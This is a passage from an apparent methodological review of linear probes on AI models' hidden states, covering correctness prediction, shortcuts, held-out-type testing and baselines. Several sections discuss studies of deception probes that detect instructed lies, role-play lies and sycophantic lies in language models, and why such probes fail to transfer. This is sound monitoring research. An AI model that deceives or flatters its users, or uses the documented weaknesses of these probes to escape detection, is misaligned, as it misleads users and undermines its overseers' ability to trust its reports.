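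Their other checks are inconclusive. A probe limited to the two benchmarks with four options still had near-perfect accuracy, so the benchmarks differ in more than the number of options. They report that option count alone gives 33.3% accuracy, which looks too low, because labelling every two-option question as abductive and guessing between the other two labels should give 66.7%. They also compared the model's written reasoning with descriptions of the three kinds of reasoning, and the best match agreed with the benchmark's label in 42.5% of cases, slightly above chance.

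A further experiment added the difference between two groups' average states to the model's hidden states while it answered. This corrected 40.0% of previously wrong answers, compared with 31.7% for random directions of the same size. The test used at most 15 questions, and the improvement over random directions was not statistically significant (p = 0.286). All the results come from one model with its thinking mode switched off. The model may still have separate reasoning modes, but the study shows that 100% accuracy was not evidence of them.

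Recognising which of these benchmarks a question came from would also help a correctness probe. Given the accuracies in the table, a probe that recognised only the benchmark would predict Qwen3-14B's errors with a pooled AUROC of about 0.69.

Comparing questions from a single source avoids some of the difficulty with the residual method, because the property of interest can still vary among them. *Why2Speak* (2026) did this for probes that predict when an AI model should speak up in a conversation. Many positive and negative examples came from different kinds of dialogue, so a probe could succeed by telling the kinds apart. Within one kind, the probes' performance fell close to that of a text-only baseline before the model had reasoned, but stayed near the maximum afterward.

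### What control tasks leave untested

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes on ELMo, an older text model, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. To check for memorisation, they also used a control task, in which they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it wherever the word appeared. Every occurrence of "dog" might be labelled a verb, for example. A probe can learn such labels only by memorising which word has which label.

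A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Its 0.1-point advantage on the real task could therefore come from its greater capacity.

Pimentel and colleagues object in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) that the control task is too unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so pure memorisation is the best strategy. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether control accuracy measures only the probe. Its prompting-based probe reached 74.48% on a control task, although the paper's other experiments suggested it was the most selective probe. The model's representations may themselves make random labels easier to learn.

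In Sahoo and colleagues' experiment, the real labels matched the benchmark perfectly. Control tasks can't detect this problem because their random labels have no connection with the benchmark. A linear probe could succeed on the real labels purely by recognising the benchmark and still have high selectivity, because it would do badly on the random labels. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) notes that this line of work also omits the effect of the wording placed around each question.

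### The argument for testing on a new type

A seen-type test uses new questions of the types the probe was trained on. Calculating AUROC within each type prevents the probe from gaining credit for recognising the type, but the probe can still use narrower shortcuts. If the counting questions come from two datasets, one harder than the other, the probe may learn to recognise the dataset. It may also rely on crowded pictures for counting questions and on small print for chart questions. These cues would also help on new questions of the same types, so the per-type AUROC would be high.

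A held-out type should expose such shortcuts. On questions about relative depth, for example, neither small print nor the difference between two counting datasets should predict errors. A probe should still work if it detects something that accompanies wrong answers in general, such as a sign of uncertainty in the VLM's hidden states. This argument assumes that the shortcut stops predicting errors on the new type and that the hidden states represent the intended property in the same way as on the known types.

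Some invented probabilities show how much more a held-out test can reveal. Suppose that before any test there is a 50% chance that a probe detects the intended property, and that otherwise it relies on a shortcut:

| Result | Chance of the result if the probe detects the property | Chance of the result if it uses a shortcut | Chance afterwards that it detects the property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good score on familiar types | 0.9 | 0.8 | 53% |
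| Good score on a held-out type | 0.6 | 0.1 | 86% |
| Poor score on a held-out type | 0.4 | 0.9 | 31% |

A good score on familiar types barely changes the estimate because both kinds of probe usually achieve it. The held-out test separates them better, but how much better depends on how accurate its two assumptions are. If the shortcut worked on the new type 40% of the time instead of 10%, success would raise the estimate to only 60%.

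### A bound on the error after transfer

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived conditions under which a classifier trained on one collection of data will work on another. For a probe that labels each answer right or wrong, their bound is

E_new ≤ E_train + D/2 + 4√[(2d ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m] + λ.

It holds with probability at least 1 − δ. For probes, the symbols mean the following:

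- E_new is the probe's error rate on the held-out type.
- E_train is its error rate on the training types, measured over all such questions and not just those in the training set.
- D measures how different the two sets of hidden states look to this kind of probe. Take two probes and compare how often their verdicts differ on the training types and on the held-out type. D/2 is the largest gap that any two probes can produce. Estimating it requires hidden states but no correctness labels.
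- The square root allows for estimating D from a sample. There are m hidden states from each side, and d is the VC dimension, a measure of the probe's flexibility. For a linear probe, d is the number of adjustable values, which is 4,097 for Qwen3-VL-8B.
- λ is the lowest total that a single probe can achieve when its error rates on the training types and the held-out type are added together.

The proof compares the trained probe with the best shared probe, the one that achieves λ. On the held-out type, the trained probe's error is at most the shared probe's error plus the share of questions on which the two disagree. That share is at most D/2 higher than on the training types, where it is at most the sum of the two probes' error rates. Adding these up gives E_train + D/2 + λ, and the square-root term accounts for using a sample.

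For realistic probes, the bound is too loose to guarantee anything. With 10,000 hidden states from each side and δ = 0.05, the square-root term alone is about 11.4 for Qwen3-VL-8B, although no error rate can exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take roughly 260 million hidden states from each side. Even for a probe that uses only 16 numbers, the term is about 0.74 with 10,000 states.

The evidence that hidden states carry task identity suggests that D will also be large. If a linear classifier can separate the held-out type perfectly from the training types, D/2 is 1 and the bound again allows any error rate. The probe may still transfer, because the bound covers the worst case and the direction that separates the types could be unrelated to the direction that separates right answers from wrong ones.

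λ matters because similar hidden states do not guarantee transfer. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, constructed a case with a single input number. In the training data it lies between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 above −½. In the new data it lies between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 below 1½. A rule that assigns 1 to everything between −½ and 1½ makes no errors on either set.

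Zhao and colleagues then shifted both sets onto the range from 0 to 1. The inputs now look identical, so D is zero, but the label is 1 in the upper half of the training data and in the lower half of the new data. Any rule's error rates on the two sets add up to 1, because whenever it labels a number correctly in one set, it labels the same number wrongly in the other. A layer in which counting and chart questions look alike could have the same problem if the activations that indicate a correct answer for one type indicate a wrong answer for the other.

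The bound also applies to error rates at a fixed threshold, not to AUROC. A probe may rank the answers on a new task type perfectly but score them all above a threshold of 0.5. Its AUROC would then be 1, but it would label every wrong answer as right.

### How a probe can transfer for the wrong reason

A probe's shortcut can transfer if it also works on the held-out type. In multiple-choice questions, the answer letter can be such a shortcut. A linear probe can easily read the letter from the hidden state at the last prompt token, since that state determines the first answer token. Suppose a VLM chooses A on 30 of every 100 questions of any type, and is right on 12 of those and on 49 of the other 70. A probe that gives every A answer one score and every other answer a higher one has an AUROC of 0.63 on every type. Holding out a type does not expose this shortcut, but switching to free-response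 answers might.

A probe that reads the state after the answer can also rely on answer length, which predicts errors across many types if the VLM writes longer answers when it is uncertain. A held-out type may also involve a mix of operations. Some map questions require counting and others require reading labels, so a probe that detects only those operations could score above 0.5 on maps.

General difficulty is harder to classify as a shortcut. A blurred picture or a complicated question makes errors more likely across many task types and models. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) compared two kinds of probe for predicting a text-only model's errors, one using that model's own hidden states and the other using another model's. The probes on the other model's states did as well for two of three models on factual questions and for all three on mathematics. The models often got the same questions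 right, so the other model's states indicated which questions were hard. Where the models disagreed, probes on a model's own states had a modest advantage on factual questions and none on mathematics.

Comparing several answers to the same question would separate difficulty from other signals, but a probe that reads only the prompt gives all those answers the same score. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) shows that any such score has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 within a question. The usual design has only one answer per question, so a pooled AUROC compares only answers to different questions.

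A probe may predict a VLM's errors by detecting how difficult a question is. Whether that counts as a false success depends on the researcher's claim. A warning system can use such a probe, provided the types of question users ask share the same signs of difficulty. But the probe's score does not support a claim that the VLM represents its own errors, since another model's hidden states might predict those errors equally well.

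### How a probe can fail although the property is there

A VLM could represent the correctness of its answers in every task type, but in a different direction for each. Suppose hidden states have only two numbers, and correct answers to counting questions have a higher first number. A probe trained on counting learns to read that number. Its performance on charts depends on where their correct answers lie:

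| Correct answers to chart questions have | Counting probe's AUROC on charts | Could one linear probe serve both types? |
|---|---|---|
| A higher first number | Well above 0.5 | Yes |
| A higher second number, with the first unrelated | About 0.5 | Yes, by adding the two numbers, with some loss of accuracy |
| A lower first number | Well below 0.5 | No |

If correctness on chart questions depends on the second number, the probe fails because its training data didn't train it to use that number. Adding chart questions to the training set would help. If correct chart answers instead have a lower first number, a linear probe trained on both types has to use the same weight for both and can't reverse it for charts, so λ is high. A multilayer probe could detect the task type and reverse how it uses the first number.

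Text-only models seem to have directions that differ in this way. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) estimated the direction from wrong to right answers separately for science questions, high-school biology and questions about common misconceptions. It then compared these directions by their cosine, which is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. No pair had a cosine above 0.31 in any of five models, and most cosines were between −0.17 and 0.17.

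Two directions with a low cosine can still share some signal. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero, so 0.31 would be a weak but real overlap. Errors in estimating the directions also tend to pull the cosine towards zero.

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) tested whether combining the directions from other tasks could make up for not having the target task's direction. The best linear combination did worse than a probe trained on the target task. Probes trained on all the tasks, including the target, did only slightly worse than the specialised ones. This last result is closer to the second row of the table than to the third, since one probe could work reasonably well on several tasks once its training data covered them.

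A failed transfer is still a good reason not to use that probe on the new type. To learn whether the VLM's hidden states contain any usable signal for the held-out type, a researcher needs to train a new probe on correctness labels from that type.

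## How is a held-out-type test run, and how is a failure diagnosed?

A researcher has to choose which layer to read and how strongly to apply regularisation, a penalty on large weights that keeps the probe from fitting its training examples too closely. In the procedure below, the researcher makes both choices using only the training types.

### The procedure

1. Before training any probe, fix the task types, the settings to try and the measure of success. Remove duplicates that would put the same question or image in two types.
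2. Hold out one type and set all its questions aside. Reserve some questions from each of the other types for the seen-type test.
3. For each combination of layer and regularisation strength, leave out one of the training types, train a probe on the rest, and calculate its AUROC on the type left out. Do this for each training type in turn and average the results.
4. Pick the combination with the highest average and use it to train a final probe on all the training types.
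5. Calculate the final probe's AUROC on the held-out type, and separately on the reserved questions of each training type.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for every other type, choosing the settings afresh each time.

Step 3 favours settings that work on types absent from training. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), which compares ways of testing classifiers on new kinds of data, calls this leave-one-domain-out cross-validation. It also describes a simpler method that pools validation examples from all the training domains. For a correctness probe, pooling could favour a layer where the task type is easy to read, because recognising familiar types raises a pooled AUROC.

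With 11 types, 36 layers and four regularisation strengths, step 3 requires 15,840 probes. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) reports that five-fold cross-validation at every layer of a text-only model took about 30 seconds for 5,000 examples. At that rate, step 3 would take about an hour.

Researchers also have to exclude the held-out type when calculating the mean and standard deviation used for scaling. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) standardises each entry of a VLM's hidden state using the mean and standard deviation of the training examples. Without this step, the probe's accuracy reflected the size of the activations more than the information in them. The same training values should be used to scale the held-out type, because recalculating them on its questions would adapt the probe to that type, even without correctness labels.

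In their VLM card-selection study, Dai and colleagues chose the layer separately from the final test, using four inner folds to pick the layer and five outer folds to score the probe. They treat the peaks of their layer-by-layer curves as the result of a search, not as estimates of performance on new problems. Their folds split problems of one kind, so a held-out-type test would need to use task types as the folds instead.

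### Choosing the layer on the held-out type

Suppose a probe's true AUROC on the held-out type is 0.60 at every one of 36 layers. With 100 correct and 100 wrong answers in the test, each measured AUROC has a standard error of about 0.04. If the errors at different layers were independent, the highest of the 36 measurements would average about 0.68. In practice, errors at neighbouring layers are correlated because the layers are tested on the same questions. If the correlation between any two layers' errors were 0.8, the highest measurement would still average about 0.64. Reporting only the best layer would therefore overstate the AUROC by 0.04 to 0.08 on average.

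Choosing settings on the test data is a well-known problem with other classifiers. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) reports that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz examined methods that seemed to improve transfer on Colored MNIST, a benchmark of coloured handwritten digits. Most of the gains vanished when the model was chosen without using the test environment. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) measures possible leakage as the difference in score between choosing settings on the test domain and choosing them on familiar data. The difference shrank when one choice had to serve several test domains. Picking a separate layer for each held-out type is therefore worse than picking one layer for all of them, but both use the test data.

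In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell true statements from false ones in text-only models. They chose their layer, classifier and treatment of tokens based on performance across five kinds of truth, so their transfer scores among those five are probably a little high. They did not use their datasets of sycophantic and other lies to make these choices.

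The choice of layer may matter little when the test data come from the same datasets as the training data. In results that Lee and colleagues averaged over three models and three datasets, the best layer in hindsight had an AUROC of 0.952, and always using the middle layer gave 0.941. Averaging the predictions from five layers, picked by cross-validation within the training data, gave 0.954. These tests had thousands of examples from the same datasets as the training data, and the choice of layer could matter more for transfer.

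*Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025) compares several ways to choose a layer for a new domain without using labels from that domain. One always uses the last layer, and another uses the layer that did best on validation data from the training domain. Another trains a probe at every layer and, for each example, uses the most confident one. Any of these rules is legitimate in a held-out-type test, as long as the researcher picks it before seeing the results.

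### Three ways to arrange the types

The procedure above holds out one type at a time. A researcher can also train on one type at a time, or repeatedly divide the types into a seen and an unseen group. For six types, the designs compare as follows, leaving aside the extra probes needed to choose settings:

| Design | Types in each training set | Final probes | Scores on unseen types |
|---|---|---|---|
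| Leave one type out | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Train-by-test matrix | 1 | 6 | 30 |
| Every split into three seen and three unseen | 3 | 20 | 60 |

Leaving one type out is closest to normal use, where the probe trains on every type that has labels. But it gives only one score per type, and a low score doesn't show which training types helped or hurt.

A matrix shows which pairs of types a probe transfers between and in which direction. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) has one for 25 tasks, or 600 ordered pairs of different tasks. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) has smaller matrices for text-only Gemma 3 models, with deception probes tested on three datasets: false answers given on instruction, role-play, and answers that contradict what the model appears to believe. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the role-play probe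 had an AUROC of 0.874 on instructed lies, but the instructed-lies probe had an AUROC of only 0.512 on role-play. A matrix can underestimate how well a probe trained on varied data would transfer, because each probe in the matrix is trained on only one type.

Each type is unseen in ten of the repeated splits and seen in the other ten. The researcher can therefore compare the scores for the same type when it is seen and unseen, to distinguish poor transfer from errors that are hard to predict in either case.

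### Two studies of robot control

Two 2026 studies probe π0.5, a vision-language-action model that takes camera images and an instruction and produces robot movements. They used all 20 ways of choosing three training tasks from six. The tasks are physical actions such as stacking blocks, not questions from a reasoning benchmark. The studies share several authors, so they are not independent evidence.

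The linear probe estimates the fraction of the task's time that remains, from 1 at the start to 0 at the end, and is trained only on successful runs. The alarm score is this estimate minus the fraction that would normally remain at that moment. If a normal run takes 20 seconds and the probe estimates 0.8 after 10 seconds, when 0.5 would normally remain, the alarm score is 0.3. The AUROC counts moments after a failure as positives and normal moments as negatives.

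Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, tested this on a real robot arm, with ten successful and ten failed runs per task. Across the 20 splits, the mean AUROC on unseen tasks was 0.81:

| Task | Probe trained on all six tasks | Task unseen by the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Stack a block | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Put a knife in a bowl | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Pick up one of two stacked spoons | 0.81 | 0.84 |
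| Move an open bag of candy | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Move an open bag of coffee | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Pour coffee beans | 0.26 | 0.84 |
| Mean of the six values | 0.72 | 0.81 |

The paper reports an average of 0.78 for the probe trained on all tasks, perhaps because it pools the runs. Whichever average is used, the apparent advantage of unseen tasks comes from the coffee-bean task. Without it, the means are 0.81 and 0.80. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that spilled beans are hard to see and barely change the activations, but that doesn't explain why the probe scored 0.84 when the task was unseen. With only 20 runs, chance could account for some of the difference.

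The tasks were new to the probe but not to π0.5, which Bhardwaj and colleagues had fine-tuned on all six. The alarm score rises with time even if the probe's estimate stays the same, because the share of time normally remaining keeps falling. Failed moments also come late in a run, since every moment after the failure counts as failed. Elapsed time alone would therefore probably score above 0.5 on both seen and unseen tasks, and would be a useful baseline.

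In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) report each task's score when seen and when unseen. In a simulator, they disturbed the camera images with noise, colour shifts, blur or black patches, and the alarm had to separate disturbed runs from normal ones. For whole runs, the AUROC fell from 0.910 on seen tasks to 0.851 on unseen ones, with drops of 0.02 to 0.09 on each of the six tasks. For single planning steps, it rose from 0.796 to 0.833, with gains on five of the six tasks. The two measures lead to opposite conclusions about whether unseen tasks are harder, so researchers should choose one before running the test.

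The same study trained probes on every combination of one to nine of its ten tasks and measured how well they predicted progress on the remaining tasks. It used R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. The mean R² rose from about 0.05 with one training task to 0.37 with three, then levelled off. The best combination reached about 0.85 with eight tasks, but it was chosen by its score on the unseen tasks, so this figure is inflated in the same way as the score of a layer picked on test data. At every number of training tasks, some combinations transferred badly.

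The probe succeeded on unseen tasks, but it apparently estimated progress from the images alone, without using the instruction. When the instruction named a different object, such as an apple instead of a pear, the estimate barely changed. Holding out tasks could not reveal this because the instructions in the held-out runs also matched the scenes.

### Retained margin

The drop from a seen-type AUROC to a held-out one is easier to compare across studies as a share of what the probe had to lose:

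retained margin = (held-out AUROC − 0.5) / (seen-type AUROC − 0.5).

If the AUROC falls from 0.86 to 0.68, the retained margin is 0.18/0.36, or one half. A value of 1 means the probe lost nothing, 0 means it fell to chance, and a negative value usually means it ranks wrong answers above right ones on the new type.

Two alarms in the simulator experiments of *Progress Probes P²* scored about the same on seen tasks but very differently on unseen ones, so a seen-task score can be a poor guide to performance on new tasks. The progress probe scored 0.909 for whole runs when trained on all tasks and 0.900 on unseen ones, keeping 98% of its margin above 0.5. FAIL-Detect, which flags activations unlike those of successful runs, fell from 0.904 to 0.634 and kept 33%.

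The ratio is unreliable when the seen-type AUROC is close to 0.5, and meaningless when that AUROC is below 0.5. For the coffee beans, the ratio would be 0.34/(−0.24), or about −1.4, even though the probe did well on the unseen task. Papers should therefore report both AUROCs alongside the ratio.

A low retained margin can also mean that errors on the held-out type are hard for any probe to predict. Suppose a probe trained on the held-out type itself reaches an AUROC of only 0.72. A transferred probe with an AUROC of 0.68 then achieves 82% (0.18/0.22) of the margin available on that type, even though it retains only half of its seen-type margin.

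### Uncertainty over types as well as questions

Even a very narrow confidence interval doesn't show how well a probe works on other types if it reflects only the choice of questions. Kumar's probe for instructed lies in the 27-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 1.000 on its own dataset, with a 95% interval from 0.999 to 1.000. Its AUROC was 0.460 on role-play and 0.147 on answers that contradict the model's beliefs.

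A claim about new task types must allow for variation between types. In the robot-arm experiment, the scores on the six unseen tasks have a standard deviation of 0.118. The standard error of their mean is 0.118/√6, or about 0.048, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.68 to 0.93 for the mean. The 95% interval for the score on one further task runs from about 0.48 to the maximum of 1. These calculations treat the six tasks as a random sample from a normal distribution, which is not true, but the width of the intervals still shows how little six tasks can establish. More runs per task would reduce the noise in each score but not the real differences between tasks.

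The results from the 20 splits are not independent, because the splits reuse the same six tasks and 120 test runs, and their training sets overlap. Dividing the standard deviation across splits by √20 would therefore make the mean look more certain than it is.

A two-level bootstrap is one way to include both sources of uncertainty. The researcher draws types with replacement, then draws questions with replacement within each chosen type, keeping questions about the same image together. They repeat this a few thousand times, recalculating the mean AUROC each time, and the spread of those means reflects both sources. With only five or six types, the intervals tend to be too narrow, so the researcher should also report the score for each type.

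### Baselines

An AUROC of 0.68 on a held-out type is above chance, but a much simpler method might do as well. Four comparisons help to interpret it:

| Comparison | Informative result | What the result rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only classifier | The probe does better | The wording alone explains the predictions |
| The model's output confidence | The probe does better | The output already gives an equally good warning |
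| Probe on another model's hidden states | The original probe does better | The probe detects only difficulty that another model's states also reveal |
| Probe trained on the target type | This probe does well | The hidden states contain no usable signal for that type |

The text-only classifier should be trained on the same task types as the probe and tested on the same held-out questions. Kumar used logistic regression on word frequencies, with more weight on rare words. For the two larger models, this baseline scored below 0.5, which exaggerates the probe's advantage, as Kumar points out. Counting baseline scores below 0.5 as 0.5 would be fairer. A text-only classifier can't detect that a picture is blurred or crowded, so for a VLM it would be useful to add a classifier trained on features from a separate image encoder.

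If the probe uses hidden states from after the answer, the baseline should use the answer too. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that ten simple features of the visible answer matched or beat hidden-state probes when text-only models wrote free-form answers. It also found that rough automatic correctness labels can create a false signal that persists in transfer tests. For example, if a grader tends to reject long answers, length will be linked to the "wrong" label in every task type, and a probe could then use length to predict the labels on task types it wasn't trained on.

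A VLM's output confidence can be measured as the probability of its chosen letter or the gap between its two most likely options. The same paper compared such a gap with a probe on puzzles about an ant moving on a grid, where the model judged whether a stated final position was right. On short paths, the output gap scored 0.59 and the probe 0.70, where 0.5 is chance. On paths too long for the model to follow, they scored 0.54 and 0.58, so the probe added little.

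*Masked by Consensus* compares a probe trained on the original model's hidden states with one trained on another model's. It trains both probes on all the training questions, then compares them on test questions that only one of the models answered correctly. Training only on such disagreements would let a probe predict the original model's success from the other model's failure.

A probe on the other model can be a strong baseline. In *External Observers May See More Clearly*, Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) found that one text-only model's states could locate the start of another's hallucinations at least as well as the generating model's own states, even when the observing model was smaller. In the robot simulator, a progress probe on π0.5 had an AUROC of 0.93, and one on PaliGemma, the VLM from which π0.5 was built, had 0.88, so most of the signal was available from a model that had never learned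 to control a robot.

The probe trained on the target type needs training questions that are not in the final test. It should also have about as many training examples as the transferred probe, because otherwise a lower score might reflect a shortage of data.

### Checking for a shifted threshold

If accuracy is poor on the held-out type, the first step is to check the AUROC within that type. If the AUROC is high, the probe still ranks correct answers above wrong ones, and only its scores have shifted relative to the threshold.

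A small set of labelled questions from the new type is enough to choose a new threshold or adjust the constant b in the probe's formula. This changes which answers the system accepts but not how the probe ranks them, so it can't raise a low AUROC within a type. Shifts in the probe's scores between types also affect an AUROC pooled over several held-out types, so the pooled AUROC can be low even when the probe ranks answers well within each type.

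### Checking for a different best layer

A probe may also fail because it reads a layer that suits the training types but not the new one. Kumar tests this by evaluating each pair of datasets under three conditions:

- Original layer: the probe trains on the source data at the layer that works best for the source, and reads the target data there.
- Moved weights: the same weights read the target data at the target's best layer.
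- Retrained at the target's layer: a new probe trains on the source data at the target's best layer, and reads the target data there.

A probe trained on the target data shows what is achievable. If the original probe does badly, the other scores suggest different causes:

| Moved weights | Retrained at the target's layer | Trained on the target data | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | Wrong layer, and the same weights work at the right one |
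| Low | High | High | Wrong layer, and the probe must learn new weights there |
| Low | Low | High | Different direction, or a shortcut in the source data |
| Low | Low | Low | No signal that this kind of probe can read |

Picking the best layer for the target requires labels from the target data, so a high score after retraining helps diagnose a failure but is not a held-out result.

In Kumar's experiments, changing the layer did not help on average:

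| Mean AUROC over pairs of datasets | 12 billion parameters | 27 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Original layer | 0.711 | 0.602 |
| Moved weights | 0.622 | 0.441 |
| Retrained at the target's layer | 0.663 | 0.574 |
| Trained on the target data | 0.999 | 0.999 |

Kumar concludes that the datasets have different directions. The pattern fits that explanation, but the numbers need checking. The original-layer condition is supposed to reproduce the transfer matrix. Its reported scores are 0.711 and 0.602, but the matrix's scores between different datasets average 0.575 and 0.418.

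The test also covers only two layers per pair, and the choice of best layer was close to arbitrary. On instructed lies, probes at every layer beyond the first 30% of the network scored above 0.996. When Kumar resampled the data, the best layer of the 27-billion-parameter model ranged from layer 9 to layer 61 of 62. Some other layer might transfer better. A fuller test would retrain the source probe at every layer and report each one's score on the target.

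Another of Kumar's experiments suggests that layers with equally good scores on familiar data can perform very differently on new data. Kumar trained the probe for instructed lies only on plain answers, then tested it on Shakespearean, childlike, slang and sarcastic ones. At layer 27 of the largest model, the mean AUROC on these styles was 0.485. A later experiment with the same kind of training used layer 34 and reported 0.921. Kumar attributes the difference to the layer, but something else may have changed too, because the 4-billion-parameter model's mean also rose between the two experiments, from 0.78 to 0.92, and Kumar mentions a new layer only for the largest model.

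### Checking for a different direction

If a probe trained on the target type does well and changing the layer doesn't help, the researcher can compare the two probes' weights. The ordinary cosine treats every dimension of the hidden state equally, although some hardly vary. Ying and colleagues instead use the Mahalanobis cosine,

(u·Σv) / √[(u·Σu)(v·Σv)],

where u and v are the two probes' weights and Σ is the covariance matrix of the target data. This is simply the correlation between the two probes' scores, before the sigmoid, on that data.

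Suppose two probes have weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is −0.8, so they look almost opposite. But if the first number in the hidden state has a variance of 100, the second has a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated, the Mahalanobis cosine is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9), or about 0.83. The probes largely agree because the first number dominates both scores.

In Ying and colleagues' experiments, a linear fit on the Mahalanobis cosine explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC, against 56% for the ordinary cosine. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) found a similarly strong relationship in eight combinations of model, layer and subject matter. The Mahalanobis cosine requires a probe trained on the target type, so it can help explain a failed transfer but cannot predict one before target labels exist.

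Probes trained on the two types may have different directions even if the model represents the property the same way in both, because the source probe may have learned a shortcut. Kumar's probe for instructed lies gave almost the same scores whether the model had lied or had answered correctly despite the instruction to lie. It may have detected the instruction, which would explain its failure on other kinds of deception.

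The researcher can also train one probe on all the types, including the target. Ying and colleagues' probes for ordinary truths scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, but a single probe trained on all the types did well on every type. So a shared direction existed, but the probes trained on narrower data had missed it. Because labels from the target type helped to find that direction, the combined probe still needs a test on a type left out of its training data.

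## How well do probes of text-only models transfer between task types?

A probe for a VLM usually reads the hidden states of the language model inside it, so experiments on text-only language models are the closest substitute where image studies are missing. They are also more thorough, because text benchmarks supply dozens of tasks with short answers that a program can check, and researchers can easily train a probe on each task and test it on all the others. Such comparisons are rare for image questions. The scores from text-only models may not carry over to VLMs, which can also make mistakes by misreading the image.

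Two papers from 2024 gave different early answers. Orgad and colleagues found in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* that error-detecting probes failed to generalise across datasets. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* trained a single probe on more than 40 datasets and found that adding more kinds of data improved transfer more than adding examples.

### Twenty-five reasoning tasks

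The largest matrix comes from *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. Its 25 tasks are the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K, the yes/no benchmark StrategyQA, and 23 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult puzzles and language questions. The paper sorts the 25 tasks into six types of reasoning: arithmetic, logical, temporal, spatial, causal and linguistic.

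These probes don't predict whether the model's answer is correct. They predict the result of an experiment on a single hidden state:

1. The model writes out its reasoning for a question, and the researchers save the hidden state at each token it generates.
2. The model receives the same question again, with an instruction to give only the answer.
3. The researchers replace the state at the last token of this prompt with one of the saved states from the same layer, and the model continues from there.
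4. If the model now answers correctly, the saved state is labelled "recovering". Otherwise it is labelled "failed".

A model's reasoning can contain recovering states even when it ends in a wrong answer. On one arithmetic problem whose answer is 48, the model answered −40 directly and 80 after reasoning, but some states from that reasoning led to 48 when inserted. On average, 17% of saved states were recovering in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B.

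For each task, a linear probe learned to predict this label from the saved state. For the transfer test, each probe trained on one task and then scored the states from the other 24:

| Mean AUROC | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from the training task | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Another task of the same reasoning type | 0.710 | 0.672 |
| A task of a different reasoning type | 0.654 | 0.623 |

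In each model, 587 of the 600 task pairs had an AUROC above 0.5. That count overstates transfer, because an AUROC of 0.51 counts as much as one of 0.90. LLaMA's probes have an average retained margin of about 63% on tasks of the same type and 46% on other types. For Qwen, the averages are 58% and 42%.

The type labels help predict transfer. When the researchers shuffled the labels among the tasks 100,000 times, no shuffle produced as large a gap between same-type and different-type pairs. But most of the loss occurs when a probe is tested on any task other than the one it was trained on. For LLaMA, the probe's score drops by 0.126 on another task of the same type, and by only a further 0.056 on a task of a different type. The same-type average may also overstate transfer within a type, because BIG-Bench Hard has three versions of one logic puzzle and three of one object-tracking puzzle, which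 differ only in the number of objects. Pairs of these near-duplicates make up 12 of the 92 same-type pairs.

Probes could use a state's position in the reasoning as a shortcut, since earlier states recover the answer more often. To check this, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which left position as the only useful cue. Probes trained on the shuffled labels had a mean transfer AUROC of 0.518 for LLaMA and 0.507 for Qwen, so position explains very little of the transfer.

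The grading rule counts a saved state as failed if the model states no readable answer after the insertion. A probe could therefore also gain some credit by detecting states that lead the model to give any answer at all, and such states might look similar across tasks. Separating "no answer" from "wrong answer" would show how much this shortcut matters.

Like any matrix of this kind, this one may understate how well a probe trained on many tasks would transfer.

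### Arithmetic and yes/no questions

Arithmetic is the clearest exception in LLaMA. Probes trained on it had average AUROCs of only 0.55 to 0.60 on the other types, and probes trained on the other types scored 0.55 to 0.63 on arithmetic. Transfer among the remaining five types ranged from 0.62 to 0.75. But probes transferred better among the three arithmetic tasks than between arithmetic and any other type. Qwen showed a similar pattern.

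The paper suggests that arithmetic requires more computation over several steps, so its recovering states may have a structure that other tasks lack. But the three arithmetic tasks are the only ones with numeric answers. Of the other 22, 16 are multiple-choice and six are true/false or yes/no. Either the computation or the answer format could explain the gap. Rewriting the arithmetic questions as multiple-choice would help separate these explanations, because it would change the format but leave the computation much the same.

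The arithmetic results also show why transfer between two mathematics benchmarks is an easy test. The benchmarks can differ in difficulty but still have numeric answers and require much of the same calculation. A probe could transfer between them and still do little better than chance on logic or language questions.

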